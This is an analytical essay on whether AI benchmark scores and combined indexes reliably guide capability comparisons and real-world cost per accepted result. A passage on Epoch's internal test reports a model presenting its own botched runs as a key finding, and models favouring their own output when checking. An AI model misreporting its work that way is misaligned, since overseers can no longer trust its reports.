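The 77% is encouraging for relying on general measures of capability, but it comes from an average of eleven benchmarks, three of them economic, and does not show that a single headline benchmark would do as well. The average correlation between two of Zhu's twelve benchmarks was 0.79. Squaring it suggests that one benchmark typically explains about 62% of the variance in another. The comparison with 77% is rough because 0.79 is a rank correlation and covers all pairs, not just those with an economic benchmark.

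Averaging benchmark scores helps because the quirks of individual tests partly cancel out, much as an index based half on burger prices and half on haircut prices came closer to the basket than either price did alone.

Even the average leaves large errors for individual models, typically a little under half a standard deviation. If scores on the hidden benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the prediction is typically off by nine or ten points, enough to put two models with similar scores in the wrong order. Using several factors doesn't prevent such errors either. A version of Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored more than one standard deviation higher on GDPval than its factors predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored clearly lower than predicted.

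The gain from 77% to 81% is small, but it is statistically reliable with the linear methods that fitted best, and most of the eight other benchmarks showed a similar gain. With methods based on decision trees, the plain average predicted better. Zhu gives the linear methods more weight because the tree methods fitted the economic benchmarks worse whichever information they used. That seems reasonable with only 96 configurations, but the case for several factors would be stronger if it didn't depend on the method.

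### A protocol for new benchmarks

Zhu turns the two checks into a protocol for anyone who claims that a new benchmark measures something distinct:

1. **Structure.** Remove the date trend from every benchmark, run a factor analysis on what remains, and see whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. **Prediction.** Hide the new benchmark and predict it from the others, once with their plain average and once with several factors. See whether the factors do better by more than chance.

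In Zhu's interpretation, a benchmark that passes both tests adds a new ability to the set. One that passes only the prediction test, as the economic benchmarks did, shares something with other benchmarks beyond the general factor, but not enough to form a separate factor. A benchmark that fails both tests is just another measure of general progress.

Both tests are useful because a developer can run them with scores and dates that leaderboards already publish. Passing the prediction test shows that the existing benchmarks contain more information about the new one than their average does, but not that the new benchmark adds information the others lack. If the others predicted it perfectly, it would be redundant as a measure of these models even if it passed the test.

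The verdict on benchmarks that fail both tests also seems too harsh. A benchmark that nothing else can predict would probably fail the prediction test as well, even if it measured something new. The image version of Raven's matrices, a test of completing grids of visual patterns, may be an example. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), models' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks, though the comparison covered at most ten models.

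In a separate analysis of 156 models and ten standard benchmarks, Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor that explained 75% of the variance. So the usual benchmarks can share a strong general factor even if an unusual one has almost no correlation with them. Zhu accepts that a benchmark for an ability that existing benchmarks don't cover needs outside evidence, which could come from results in actual work.

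### Model size, and whether the general factor is weakening

Differences in model size can also make scores rise together. Zhu couldn't adjust for size in the main analysis because developers rarely publish the sizes of their newest models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 open models of known size and their scores on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, an older collection of logic and language puzzles.

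The average rank correlation between pairs of task types was 0.64. It ranged from 0.93, for two tasks that involve looking up the attributes of listed objects, to 0.11, for a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars. When Kearns subtracted from each model's score the score expected for its size, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is best understood as a proxy for model size. But three quarters of the average correlation remains after adjusting for size, so size can't be the whole explanation. Some of the remainder may come from release date, or from differences in training between models of the same size.

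How dominant the general factor looks also depends on technical choices. Before including size in the model, Kearns found that the largest factor held 72% of the common variance assuming a straight-line relation between ability and scores, but 41% assuming an S-shaped curve. Zhu at first attributed that fall to the correction for size and set the 15-point pass mark on that basis, a mistake Zhu discloses in the paper. In Zhu's own data, a similar transformation of the scores raised the first factor's share to 92%. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and Lewis's complaint about assumed curves matters more here than it did for the ranking of models.

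*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines whether the general factor is weakening over time. The first component (closely related to the first factor) explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to a change in how developers improved their models. They first took the same approach, using larger models and more data, then began to specialize in areas such as code and step-by-step reasoning.

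The evidence for a decline is weak. Each period contains only seven models, and no second component passed the test against chance in either. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80%, so some of them may have been close to the maximum score on the older tests, where small chance differences can determine their ranking. Zhu's data from July 2026, which include several much harder benchmarks, still show one dominant factor.

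Krakauer also removed the date trend from the scores of all 19 models with complete data, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. In this sample too, release date inflates the general factor but doesn't account for all of it.

### Why agreement shrinks among similar models

Correlations across many years of models can give a buyer too much confidence. Epoch AI notes that METR's time-horizon measurements run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, so other benchmarks are more likely to disagree with its ranking. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* partly attributes the high correlations on tests where current models do differ to the wide range of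 release dates. Burger prices had a 98% fit with exchange rates for a similar reason, since the units of different currencies vary so widely in value.

We can calculate how much the correlation between two benchmarks falls when the range of scores narrows. Suppose benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.90 across all models, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance of B is 20², or 400. A accounts for 81% (0.90²) of this variance, or 324, and the remaining 76 is scatter.

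Now suppose a buyer considers only models with similar scores on A, so that their standard deviation on A is 6 points, 30% of the original. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the part of B that goes with A falls to 9% of 324, or about 29. The scatter is still 76. A now accounts for 29 out of 105, or 28%, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.53. Statisticians call this range restriction, and the general formula is:

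new correlation = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the original correlation and u is the share of the original spread that remains. The table's right-hand column is calculated from Epoch AI's median, which is treated as an ordinary correlation.

| Share of the original spread | Starting from 0.90 | Starting from 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.31 |
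| 10% | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The formula assumes that the two scores are related by a straight line, that the scatter is equally wide at every level, and that the buyer has selected models by their scores on one of the two benchmarks. In practice, scores can't exceed 100%, so the line bends and the scatter narrows near the top. Buyers also choose models by price, release date or several scores at once, which could make the correlation fall by more or less than the table shows.

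In this example, the two benchmarks measure the same things as before, and their relation to each other hasn't changed. A low correlation among this year's best models is therefore not evidence that the abilities being measured have become less related. This is another reason for caution about Krakauer's decline. A correlation of 0.90 across all models also doesn't show that a model with a three-point lead on one benchmark will lead on another.

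Zhu advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time, so that they don't mistake the date trend for a difference between products. This is sensible, but it often leaves buyers with a narrow range of models, where one benchmark is least informative about the others.

### One deep ability or many trained ones

None of these statistics explains why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers work on them all because customers want them all.

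Some past AI systems had narrow skills and others had broad ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo played go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word in web text and ended up beating programs built for particular language tasks.

Epoch AI found that the general component explained about half the variance in its data, and it examined the rest for patterns. The next component gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work over many steps, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so a colleague called it "Claude".

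This "Claudiness" fits the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on programming and multi-step tasks, and that did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI calls the evidence weak. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence, though that spending would also make sense if training in one field improved performance in others.

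Some evidence points the other way. Epoch AI reports that on MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding large programs from scratch, models do nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in common ones. One candidate for a deep ability is keeping reasoning coherent over long stretches of text, which would help with almost any long task.

Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one.

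Their version predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. However, only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score, so the researchers had to add assumptions, such as experts being at least as good as average people at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of their ten runs placed some of the human groups and older models differently.

The choice of benchmarks may also hide separate abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that studies finding only one to three abilities use too narrow a set of tests, often mostly reasoning and mathematics. It also argues that having so few abilities is inconsistent with models' strikingly uneven performance. The second objection has some force, but a model with one strong general ability could still have weak spots in areas that contribute little to the total variance.

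If a deep ability drives the scores, a model that gains ten points on a programming test will probably also get better at summarizing Indonesian contracts for the law firm in Jakarta. If the gains are contingent, that improvement depends on whether the developer also worked on Indonesian or on legal documents. Epoch AI suggests trying models on unusual tasks that developers are unlikely to have trained for, but outsiders can't be sure which tasks those are because they don't know what the training data contain.

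Neither explanation works like trade. Traders close gaps in silver prices by profiting from them, but nobody can buy a model's surplus programming skill and resell it as translation. A developer who sees a gap between two of a model's scores may train the next version differently, but has to pay for that training and may decide that too few customers want the improvement.

The wage level is the closest economic counterpart to a deep ability. Haircuts and burgers are both expensive in Zurich because both require local labor, even though nobody trades one for the other. Economists can observe wages directly and trace their effect on each product's price, but AI researchers have to infer from the scores alone whether a common cause exists.

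## Adding the local costs that a benchmark leaves out

A Big Mac's price in Zurich includes Zurich wages and rents. More than half of the price pays for local inputs like these, which is why it is a fair guide to how expensive a country is. A benchmark score leaves out local conditions, and this is the most serious flaw in comparing it to the burger's price. A good tester deliberately keeps those conditions out by holding one setup fixed, so better testing won't reveal them.

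A user estimating the cost of AI work has to work out the local costs separately. Somebody competent has to check the results, and somebody has to connect the model to the firm's software and give it background that exists only in old emails or colleagues' memories. Mistakes that the checker misses can be expensive, and the model may be less accurate in the local language or cost more to run in it.

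### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine a model's price and its accuracy in one figure:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts on average to produce one correct answer (1 ÷ 0.8). At $4 an attempt, each correct answer costs $5.

The study compared ten models from 2024 and early 2025, assuming that the user would choose either the model or a human expert for each problem, whichever was cheaper. The cheapest models gave the best value on two-digit addition, which all ten did well. On competition mathematics, reasoning models gave better value despite their higher prices, because the cheap models often failed and the expert then had to do the work.

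The expert's pay affects which model is the best value. When Erol and colleagues switched to Indian pay rates, OpenAI's o1 dropped from second to fourth of the ten models on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, which were cheaper to run, overtook it. Each failure costs less when the expert is paid less, so paying for accuracy is less worthwhile. Erol and colleagues describe the overall shift toward cheap models as slight.

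Their main results leave out the cost of checking answers, though they explain how to add it. One of their experiments shows why it matters. They told a small model to answer a multiple-choice science test at random. With four options, a guess is right about a quarter of the time and costs almost nothing, so each correct answer cost about $0.0002. The best of the ten models, with an expert to fall back on, cost about $8 per correct answer. Guessing looks so much cheaper only because its figure excludes the cost of finding out which guesses are right.

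### Adding the checker's wage

To include checking, we can add its cost to every attempt:

cost per accepted result = (c + wh) ÷ s

Here c is the model's cost per attempt, w is the local hourly wage of the person who checks, h is the hours of checking per attempt, and s is the share of attempts the checker accepts. The whole cost is divided by s because rejected work takes up the checker's time too. For the law firm in Jakarta, the formula gives (2 + 5) ÷ 0.5 = $14 per summary, as before.

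The following example is invented. Model X costs $4 per attempt, and users accept 80% of its work. Model Y costs $0.40, and users accept 60%. Checking takes half an hour with either model, and a person could do the whole job in one hour.

| Hourly wage | Model X | Model Y | Person without AI | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $42.50 | $50.67 | $60.00 | X |
| $20.80 | $18.00 | $18.00 | $20.80 | X and Y equal |
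| $6 | $8.75 | $5.67 | $6.00 | Y |
| $3 | $6.88 | $3.17 | $3.00 | Person |

A benchmark would rank X first everywhere, while a cost-of-pass that leaves out the cost of checking would always put Y first, at $0.67 against $5 for X. Each ranking is wrong for some of these users.

The order changes because users spend more time checking Y's attempts. On average, they have to check 1.67 of Y's attempts to get one they accept, compared with 1.25 of X's. Using Y therefore adds 12.5 minutes of work but saves $4.33 in model fees. At a wage of $20.80 an hour, that time is worth $4.33, so X is cheaper above that wage and Y is cheaper below it.

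At $6 an hour X isn't worth using at all. Even if users accepted everything it produced, each result would cost $7, and a person would charge $6. In general, if a person needs H hours to do the job alone, AI saves money only when:

s > (c + wh) ÷ wH

For Y at $6 an hour, the right-hand side is 57%, so its 60% is only just enough.

AI work is much cheaper in dollars where wages are low, but it can be more expensive relative to hiring a person. X costs 71% as much as a person paid $60 an hour and 146% as much as one paid $6. Similarly, tablets cost about as much in Shanghai as in New York, but people in Shanghai have to work longer to buy one. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) assert in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks. The formula suggests this will be true of more tasks in Jakarta than in Zurich.

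### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but in practice a model tends to fail again on a task it has already failed. Suppose X always gets the same 80% of contracts right and the other 20% wrong. A second attempt is then a waste of money, and the firm should give each rejected contract to a person. At $60 an hour, this costs $46 per contract (4 + 30 + 0.2 × 60) instead of $42.50. However, a user who tells the model what was wrong may have a better chance the second time.

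Checking time probably differs between models as well. A lawyer can reject an obviously bad summary in a minute, but a fluent summary that leaves out one clause may take longer to check than the half hour assumed here. Checkers in different places may also differ in skill, and if a lower-paid checker needs twice as long, the saving disappears.

The formula also assumes that checkers catch every mistake and that connecting the model to the firm's systems is free. We can add both costs:

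cost per accepted result = (c + wh) ÷ s + F ÷ N + eL

F is the cost of setting up the model, which the firm spreads over N accepted results. e is the share of accepted results with a serious mistake that the checker missed, and L is the average loss from such a mistake.

A firm that spends $5,000 on setup adds $5 to the cost of each summary if it needs 1,000 of them, but five cents if it needs 100,000. Setup costs can therefore make AI too expensive for a small firm even if it uses the same model and pays the same wages as a large one.

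Missed mistakes can change how the models rank on cost. At $6 an hour, Y is $3.08 cheaper than X per accepted summary. If Y has one more serious missed mistake per hundred accepted summaries, X becomes cheaper once such a mistake costs more than $308 on average, which is a low threshold for a contract summary.

### Files that the model hasn't seen

Most benchmark questions contain all the information needed to answer them, but tasks at work rarely do. In the benchmark AA-Briefcase, the model has to find what it needs in thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the requirements.

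A firm can help by having an employee collect the relevant files and explain the background, but that takes paid time. If the employee does this for every task, the time adds to the cost of each task, as checking does. If the firm can organize its files once for all later tasks, the cost belongs in F instead.

People may also avoid this effort by giving the model only the part of a task that needs little background. In polling by Epoch AI, people who used AI at work still mostly used it for part of a task. Someone has to divide the job and put the pieces back together. Most benchmarks don't test that either, because their tasks are already narrow.

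### Language and token counts

Developers usually charge by the token. A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens, and a common string of letters can be a single token. Tokenizers built mostly from English text therefore tend to divide English into fewer tokens than less common languages, especially those with other scripts. The list price per token is the same everywhere, so a contract in one of these languages tends to cost more to process than the same contract in English.

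*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading a 50,000-token contract would cost 40 cents and writing a 2,000-token summary would cost 8 cents, before any charge for the model's reasoning. In a language that needed twice as many tokens, the total would rise from 48 to 96 cents. For a law firm in Zurich, the extra 48 cents would be negligible compared with its lawyers' pay.

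The difference matters more where wages are low. If token counts double the cost of both invented models and the wage is $6 an hour, an accepted result costs $13.75 with X and $6.33 with Y. The doubling moves Y from slightly cheaper than the person to slightly more expensive.

Token counts also differ between models and between tasks, so a firm can't read c off a price list and has to measure it on its own work. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that, on the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, Fable cost $3.76 per completed task and Astra $1.67, because Astra used far fewer tokens. In another company's programming tests, Astra cost more, at $198 against Fable's $113.

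A lower acceptance rate in the local language can matter more than the token bill. Suppose that in Indonesian, users accept only 35% of Y's work but still accept 80% of X's. At a wage of $6 an hour, Y's cost rises to $9.71 and X is again the cheaper model at $8.75, though both cost more than a person. So a firm needs to know how much of the model's work its own staff would accept, because a published success rate can give the wrong answer even when the firm puts its own wage into the formula.

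### What review does to GDPval's savings

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for most of the formula. Its analysis uses 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. An experienced professional took 404 minutes per task on average, which costs $361 at median American wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86.

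They calculated how many times cheaper each model was than the professional in three situations. In the first, the user accepts the model's work without review. In the second, a professional reviews the work and redoes it if it is rejected. In the third, the professional reviews the work and keeps asking the model to try again. A figure below 1 means the model made the work more expensive.

| Model | Share judged better than the professional's work | No review | One try, then a person redoes it | Repeated tries |
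|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

These models are old now, but they show how much review can change the ranking. GPT-4o looks like the best bargain, at about seven cents a task, until the cost of review is included. It then becomes the worst choice and costs more than using no AI. Review costs 24% as much as doing the task, so a model saves money only if it succeeds more than 24% of the time. Of the four models, only GPT-4o falls short of that rate.

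Local costs such as review reduce GPT-5's cost advantage over professionals from 474 times to 1.63 times, and review limits how far a better model can raise it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 later reached parity with the professionals. A model that costs as much as GPT-5 would be about 2.1 times cheaper than a professional if reviewers accepted half of its work, and only 4.2 times cheaper if they accepted all of it but still spent $86 on each review. Beyond that, a firm can save much more only by spending less time on review.

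The local standard of quality can matter as much as the choice of model. The calculation is harsh on the models because it accepts only work that graders judged better than the professional's. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing attempts, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic. They found most of the rest usable but weaker than the professional's work, and preferred some of them to it. A user who accepts anything usable would therefore accept roughly 80% of GPT-5's work, which lowers the cost per accepted result from about $222 to $106.

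The calculation is generous in other respects. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models full instructions and left out tasks that need a company's own software, personal data or conversations with coworkers. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

They also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic, which is just under 2% of all its work. A company that skipped review would save about $360 a task, but it would lose the whole saving if a catastrophic mistake cost more than about $20,000 on average. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost a hospital more than that.

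Lower wages would not change GDPval's comparison much. GPT-5 costs about 76 cents a task, and if all wages were a tenth as high, its advantage with repeated tries would fall only from 1.6 to 1.5 times. X and Y reverse in ranking because X's $4 is large compared with the cost of half an hour of low-paid checking. Local wages affect the choice most when the model is expensive and the job is short.

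### Epoch AI's test on its own work

GDPval's graders judge finished work that they don't need to use themselves. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a test closer to what a particular user needs to know. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's index of general capability.

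The index therefore did not show the large difference between the two leading models for Epoch as an employer. The result fits the "Claudiness" that Epoch found earlier in its benchmark data, since Claude models did unusually well on office work for their general level. But this result comes from one organization with its own house style, and a firm that mostly needs scientific calculations might find the opposite.

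A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements on a checklist, so these averages are not acceptance rates. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) covers an October round with earlier models, in which the leaders also scored 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. That puts s at zero, so the formula gives an infinite cost.

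In practice an employee would often repair the work instead of discarding it. The cost is then c + w(h + r), where r is the hours spent on repair. Suppose a $60-an-hour employee needs ten hours to do a task alone, but only four to check and repair the model's version. The firm pays $240 plus the model's fee instead of $600, even though it would never accept the model's version without repairs.

A higher score reduces r only if the model gets the time-consuming parts right. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier requirements. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Rerunning the experiment might be easy, but first somebody who understands it has to realize that the finding is false.

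The Remote Labor Index measures acceptance more directly. It uses real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, nearly twice Claude Opus 4.8's share.

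At a success rate of 15.8%, AI saves money only if checking its work takes less than about 16% of the time needed to do the project, even if the model is free. For a ten-hour project, that is a little over an hour and a half, up from 15 minutes at 2.5%. This assumes that the user tries AI on every project and keeps only work that matches a professional's. Someone who can tell in advance which projects suit the model will do better.

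### When the model does its own checking

Better models might make much of this arithmetic unnecessary by checking their own work, and this has already begun for some tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. For software, automatic tests can catch many mistakes without taking anyone's time.

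Work that depends on judgment is harder to hand over. The automatic grader built for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement among the experts themselves, but its makers do not consider it a full substitute for experts. The experts' disagreement with each other also suggests that acceptable work is partly a matter of taste, so a grader that agrees with experts on average may not agree with a particular client.

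Hong also reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that bias will pass work it should reject. Checking the work with a different company's model may help, unless both models make the same mistakes. If the law or a client requires a named person to take responsibility, that person will probably want to read the work, however accurate the model is.

If self-checking succeeds, its benefits will depend on local wages. Suppose model X checks its own work, which doubles its cost to $8 but raises the acceptance rate to 90% and cuts human checking to three minutes. At $60 an hour, the cost of an accepted result falls from $42.50 to $12.22. At $6 an hour, it rises from $8.75 to $9.22, because the user has replaced cheap labor with expensive computing. The two costs are much closer together because the model's fee, which is the same everywhere, makes up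 about 73% of the cost at the higher wage and 96% at the lower one.

By contrast, a cut in a model's price lowers costs by a larger percentage where wages are lower. If X's original price fell from $4 to $0.40 and nothing else changed, an accepted result would cost 11% less at a wage of $60 an hour and 51% less at $6. At the lower wage, an accepted result from X would then cost $4.25, less than one from Y or the person.

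## Choosing between one benchmark, a combined index and separate scores

A firm can best choose which AI model to buy by measuring the cost of each result it accepts. Many people who need a measure of AI can't do this, because they have little work to test models on or their question isn't about one workplace. They have to rely on a single benchmark, an index that combines many, or several separate scores.

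### How Epoch joins benchmarks

Averaging benchmark scores works only if every model has scores on the same benchmarks, which is rare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The method handles missing scores by comparing tests through models that took both. Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 0.1 in Epoch's equation, and one model scores 73% on A and 27% on B. On the logistic curve, those scores put the model 10 points above A's difficulty and 10 points below B's, so B is 20 points harder than A. If a second model took only A, a third took only B, and both scored 50%, the third is 20 points more capable than the second.

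Real benchmarks differ in slope as well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two of the same difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 points to take its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only by about 13 points on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capability.

The index gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. A model's value can also shift slightly when Epoch adds data, even if nobody has tested that model again.

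How precisely one benchmark locates a model on this scale depends on the model's score. In a toy calculation in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a model that scores 50% on a very hard set of FrontierMath problems has an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while one that scores 95% has a value of 176, give or take 4. The exact figures rest on very simplified assumptions, but a benchmark is less informative about models that have nearly mastered it.

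### Predicting METR's time horizons

Ho and colleagues compared their combined scale with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variance.

Single benchmarks usually did worse. Twenty of the 38 had too few models in common with METR's data for a comparison, and the other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. The science test GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but that figure is based on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model.

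The comparison favors the combined scale, though less firmly than the figures suggest. Six benchmarks did better, and each had data for 13 models or fewer, which is around half the number available for the combined scale, according to Ho and colleagues. So the 0.85 probably rests on about ten held-out models, and another random split could change it noticeably. Capability and time horizons also rise with release date, which alone would produce some of the agreement.

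A stronger argument for the combined scale is that it covers a wider range of ability. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 is much more capable. Comparing models across several years requires easy tests for the old ones, hard tests for the new ones and some way to connect the two.

### An index with chosen weights

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index. It runs nine tests under the same conditions for every model and publishes a weighted average, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. The company chooses the tests and weights itself, so readers who disagree with them can see exactly what to object to. Epoch's index derives each benchmark's influence from a statistical fit, which makes that influence harder to see.

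The company has to replace its tests as models master them, and each replacement changes the scale. The index has gone through nine versions in 2026. The blogger datamager noticed that the index's top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later because the company had brought in harder tests, even though the best models had improved.

Gaps between models change too. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 in October, the lead of the best proprietary model over the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. The open-weight models had not become worse, but harder tests can spread the same models further apart, and some tests suit one group better than another.

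Even minor updates to an index can change a model's score by more than the gap between close competitors. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis updated one of the tests in its index and the AI models that grade some of the answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points. A one-point lead on the index is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

In October, Artificial Analysis added a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time, using methods similar to those behind Epoch's index. Its trends page now uses the Progress Index for charts that cover several years and the Intelligence Index to show which developer leads today. This division seems sensible because the best tests for today's models are useless for older ones.

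A joined scale can still mislead about the speed of progress. According to Epoch, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR's time horizons also began growing faster that year. Lewis doubts that the second finding confirms the first, because designers aim new benchmarks at the best current models, and a change in how they design them could affect both measures. This is a fair objection to the estimated size of the speed-up, but it gives little reason to doubt that models improved.

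### Separate scores for separate jobs

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) shows what an overall index can hide from a buyer. Google's Carbon led the index in late October with 59 points, 13 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But on AA-Briefcase, which tests models on work with thousands of office files, Kimi led by 1,678 to 1,609. These are Elo ratings, and a 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Under Artificial Analysis' conversion formula and weights, that lead adds only half a point to the overall index. A buyer who wants this kind of office work might reasonably prefer Kimi.

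Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions. In its rankings as of early November, Claude Fable 5.1 came second for economics, sixth for finance and seventh for healthcare. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in all six fields, so the separate rankings mattered only to buyers who wanted a different model, perhaps because of Opus 5.5's price.

A more basic problem for the law firm in Jakarta is that the overall index's tests are in English. Artificial Analysis tests legal work and Indonesian separately, but its Indonesian test is multiple choice. A model that does well on both tests may still be poor at summarizing Indonesian contracts.

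Epoch AI offers a compromise, with extra indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index. It explains that a model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160.

The 2026 proposal replaces Epoch's single ability with four: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering the kinds of questions found in older tests. In the August 2026 data, the leading models were above every human group in science but below the expert groups on puzzles, a difference that a single number would have hidden. But measuring each extra ability requires its own data. Nobody had run the tests that define the fourth ability on the leading models, so their positions on it came from the researchers' assumptions.

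### The same ranking with a different price fall

Choosing a good index doesn't settle what it can be used for. The clearest evidence comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which estimates how fast AI is getting cheaper.

Most models keep roughly the price they had at launch. If we follow each model's own price, as statisticians do for many products, AI became only about 7% cheaper per year between January 2025 and July 2026. But new models tend to cost about as much as the weaker ones they surpass, so buyers get more capability for the same money. Zhu measured this by estimating the capability of 782 models from 64 benchmarks, then working out how prices changed for models of equal capability:

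yearly fall in price = (yearly gain in capability × price of capability) − yearly rise in average price

The price of capability is how much more a model costs than one that is one unit less capable. Zhu measures all the price changes in logarithms. With the capability estimates taken at face value, the first term was 0.96 and the second 0.07, which gives a fall of 0.89, or 59% a year.

Ten benchmarks connect the older and newer models on Zhu's scale. Six of them, including GPQA Diamond, seem to work differently for models released in different years. Leaked questions could cause this, but so could other differences between older and newer models. When Zhu removed the six and estimated everything again, the ranking of models hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998), but the estimated fall in price shrank from 59% to 32% a year.

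The size of the effect depends on how Zhu treats errors in the capability estimates. Removing the six benchmarks lowers the yearly rate of decline by 0.51 log points in the calculation above and by 0.40 with a standard correction for those errors. With the method Zhu chose in advance, the reduction is 0.17, which could be due to chance. That method gives a fall of 40% a year with all ten benchmarks, which is the paper's main result. Without the six, it gives a fall of 29% a year.

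Two indexes can rank models in the same order but show different distances between them. Suppose three successive models score 100, 110 and 120 on one index and 100, 102 and 120 on another. Progress looks steady on the first index but speeds up sharply on the second. Without the six benchmarks, the average gain in capability in Zhu's data stayed about the same, but the price difference associated with each unit of capability fell by about half, so the same improvement counted for about half as much money.

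The Big Mac has the same weakness. Burger prices and the full basket both correctly show that China is cheaper than America. But to match the buying power of a $100,000 American salary, a company would need to pay someone in China $63,000 based on burger prices and $48,000 based on the full basket.

### Thresholds

A regulator might require extra safety checks for any model above a capability threshold. Setting that threshold on a general index is risky, because a model specialized in breaking into computers could stay under it. A regulator concerned about hacking should test for that ability directly.

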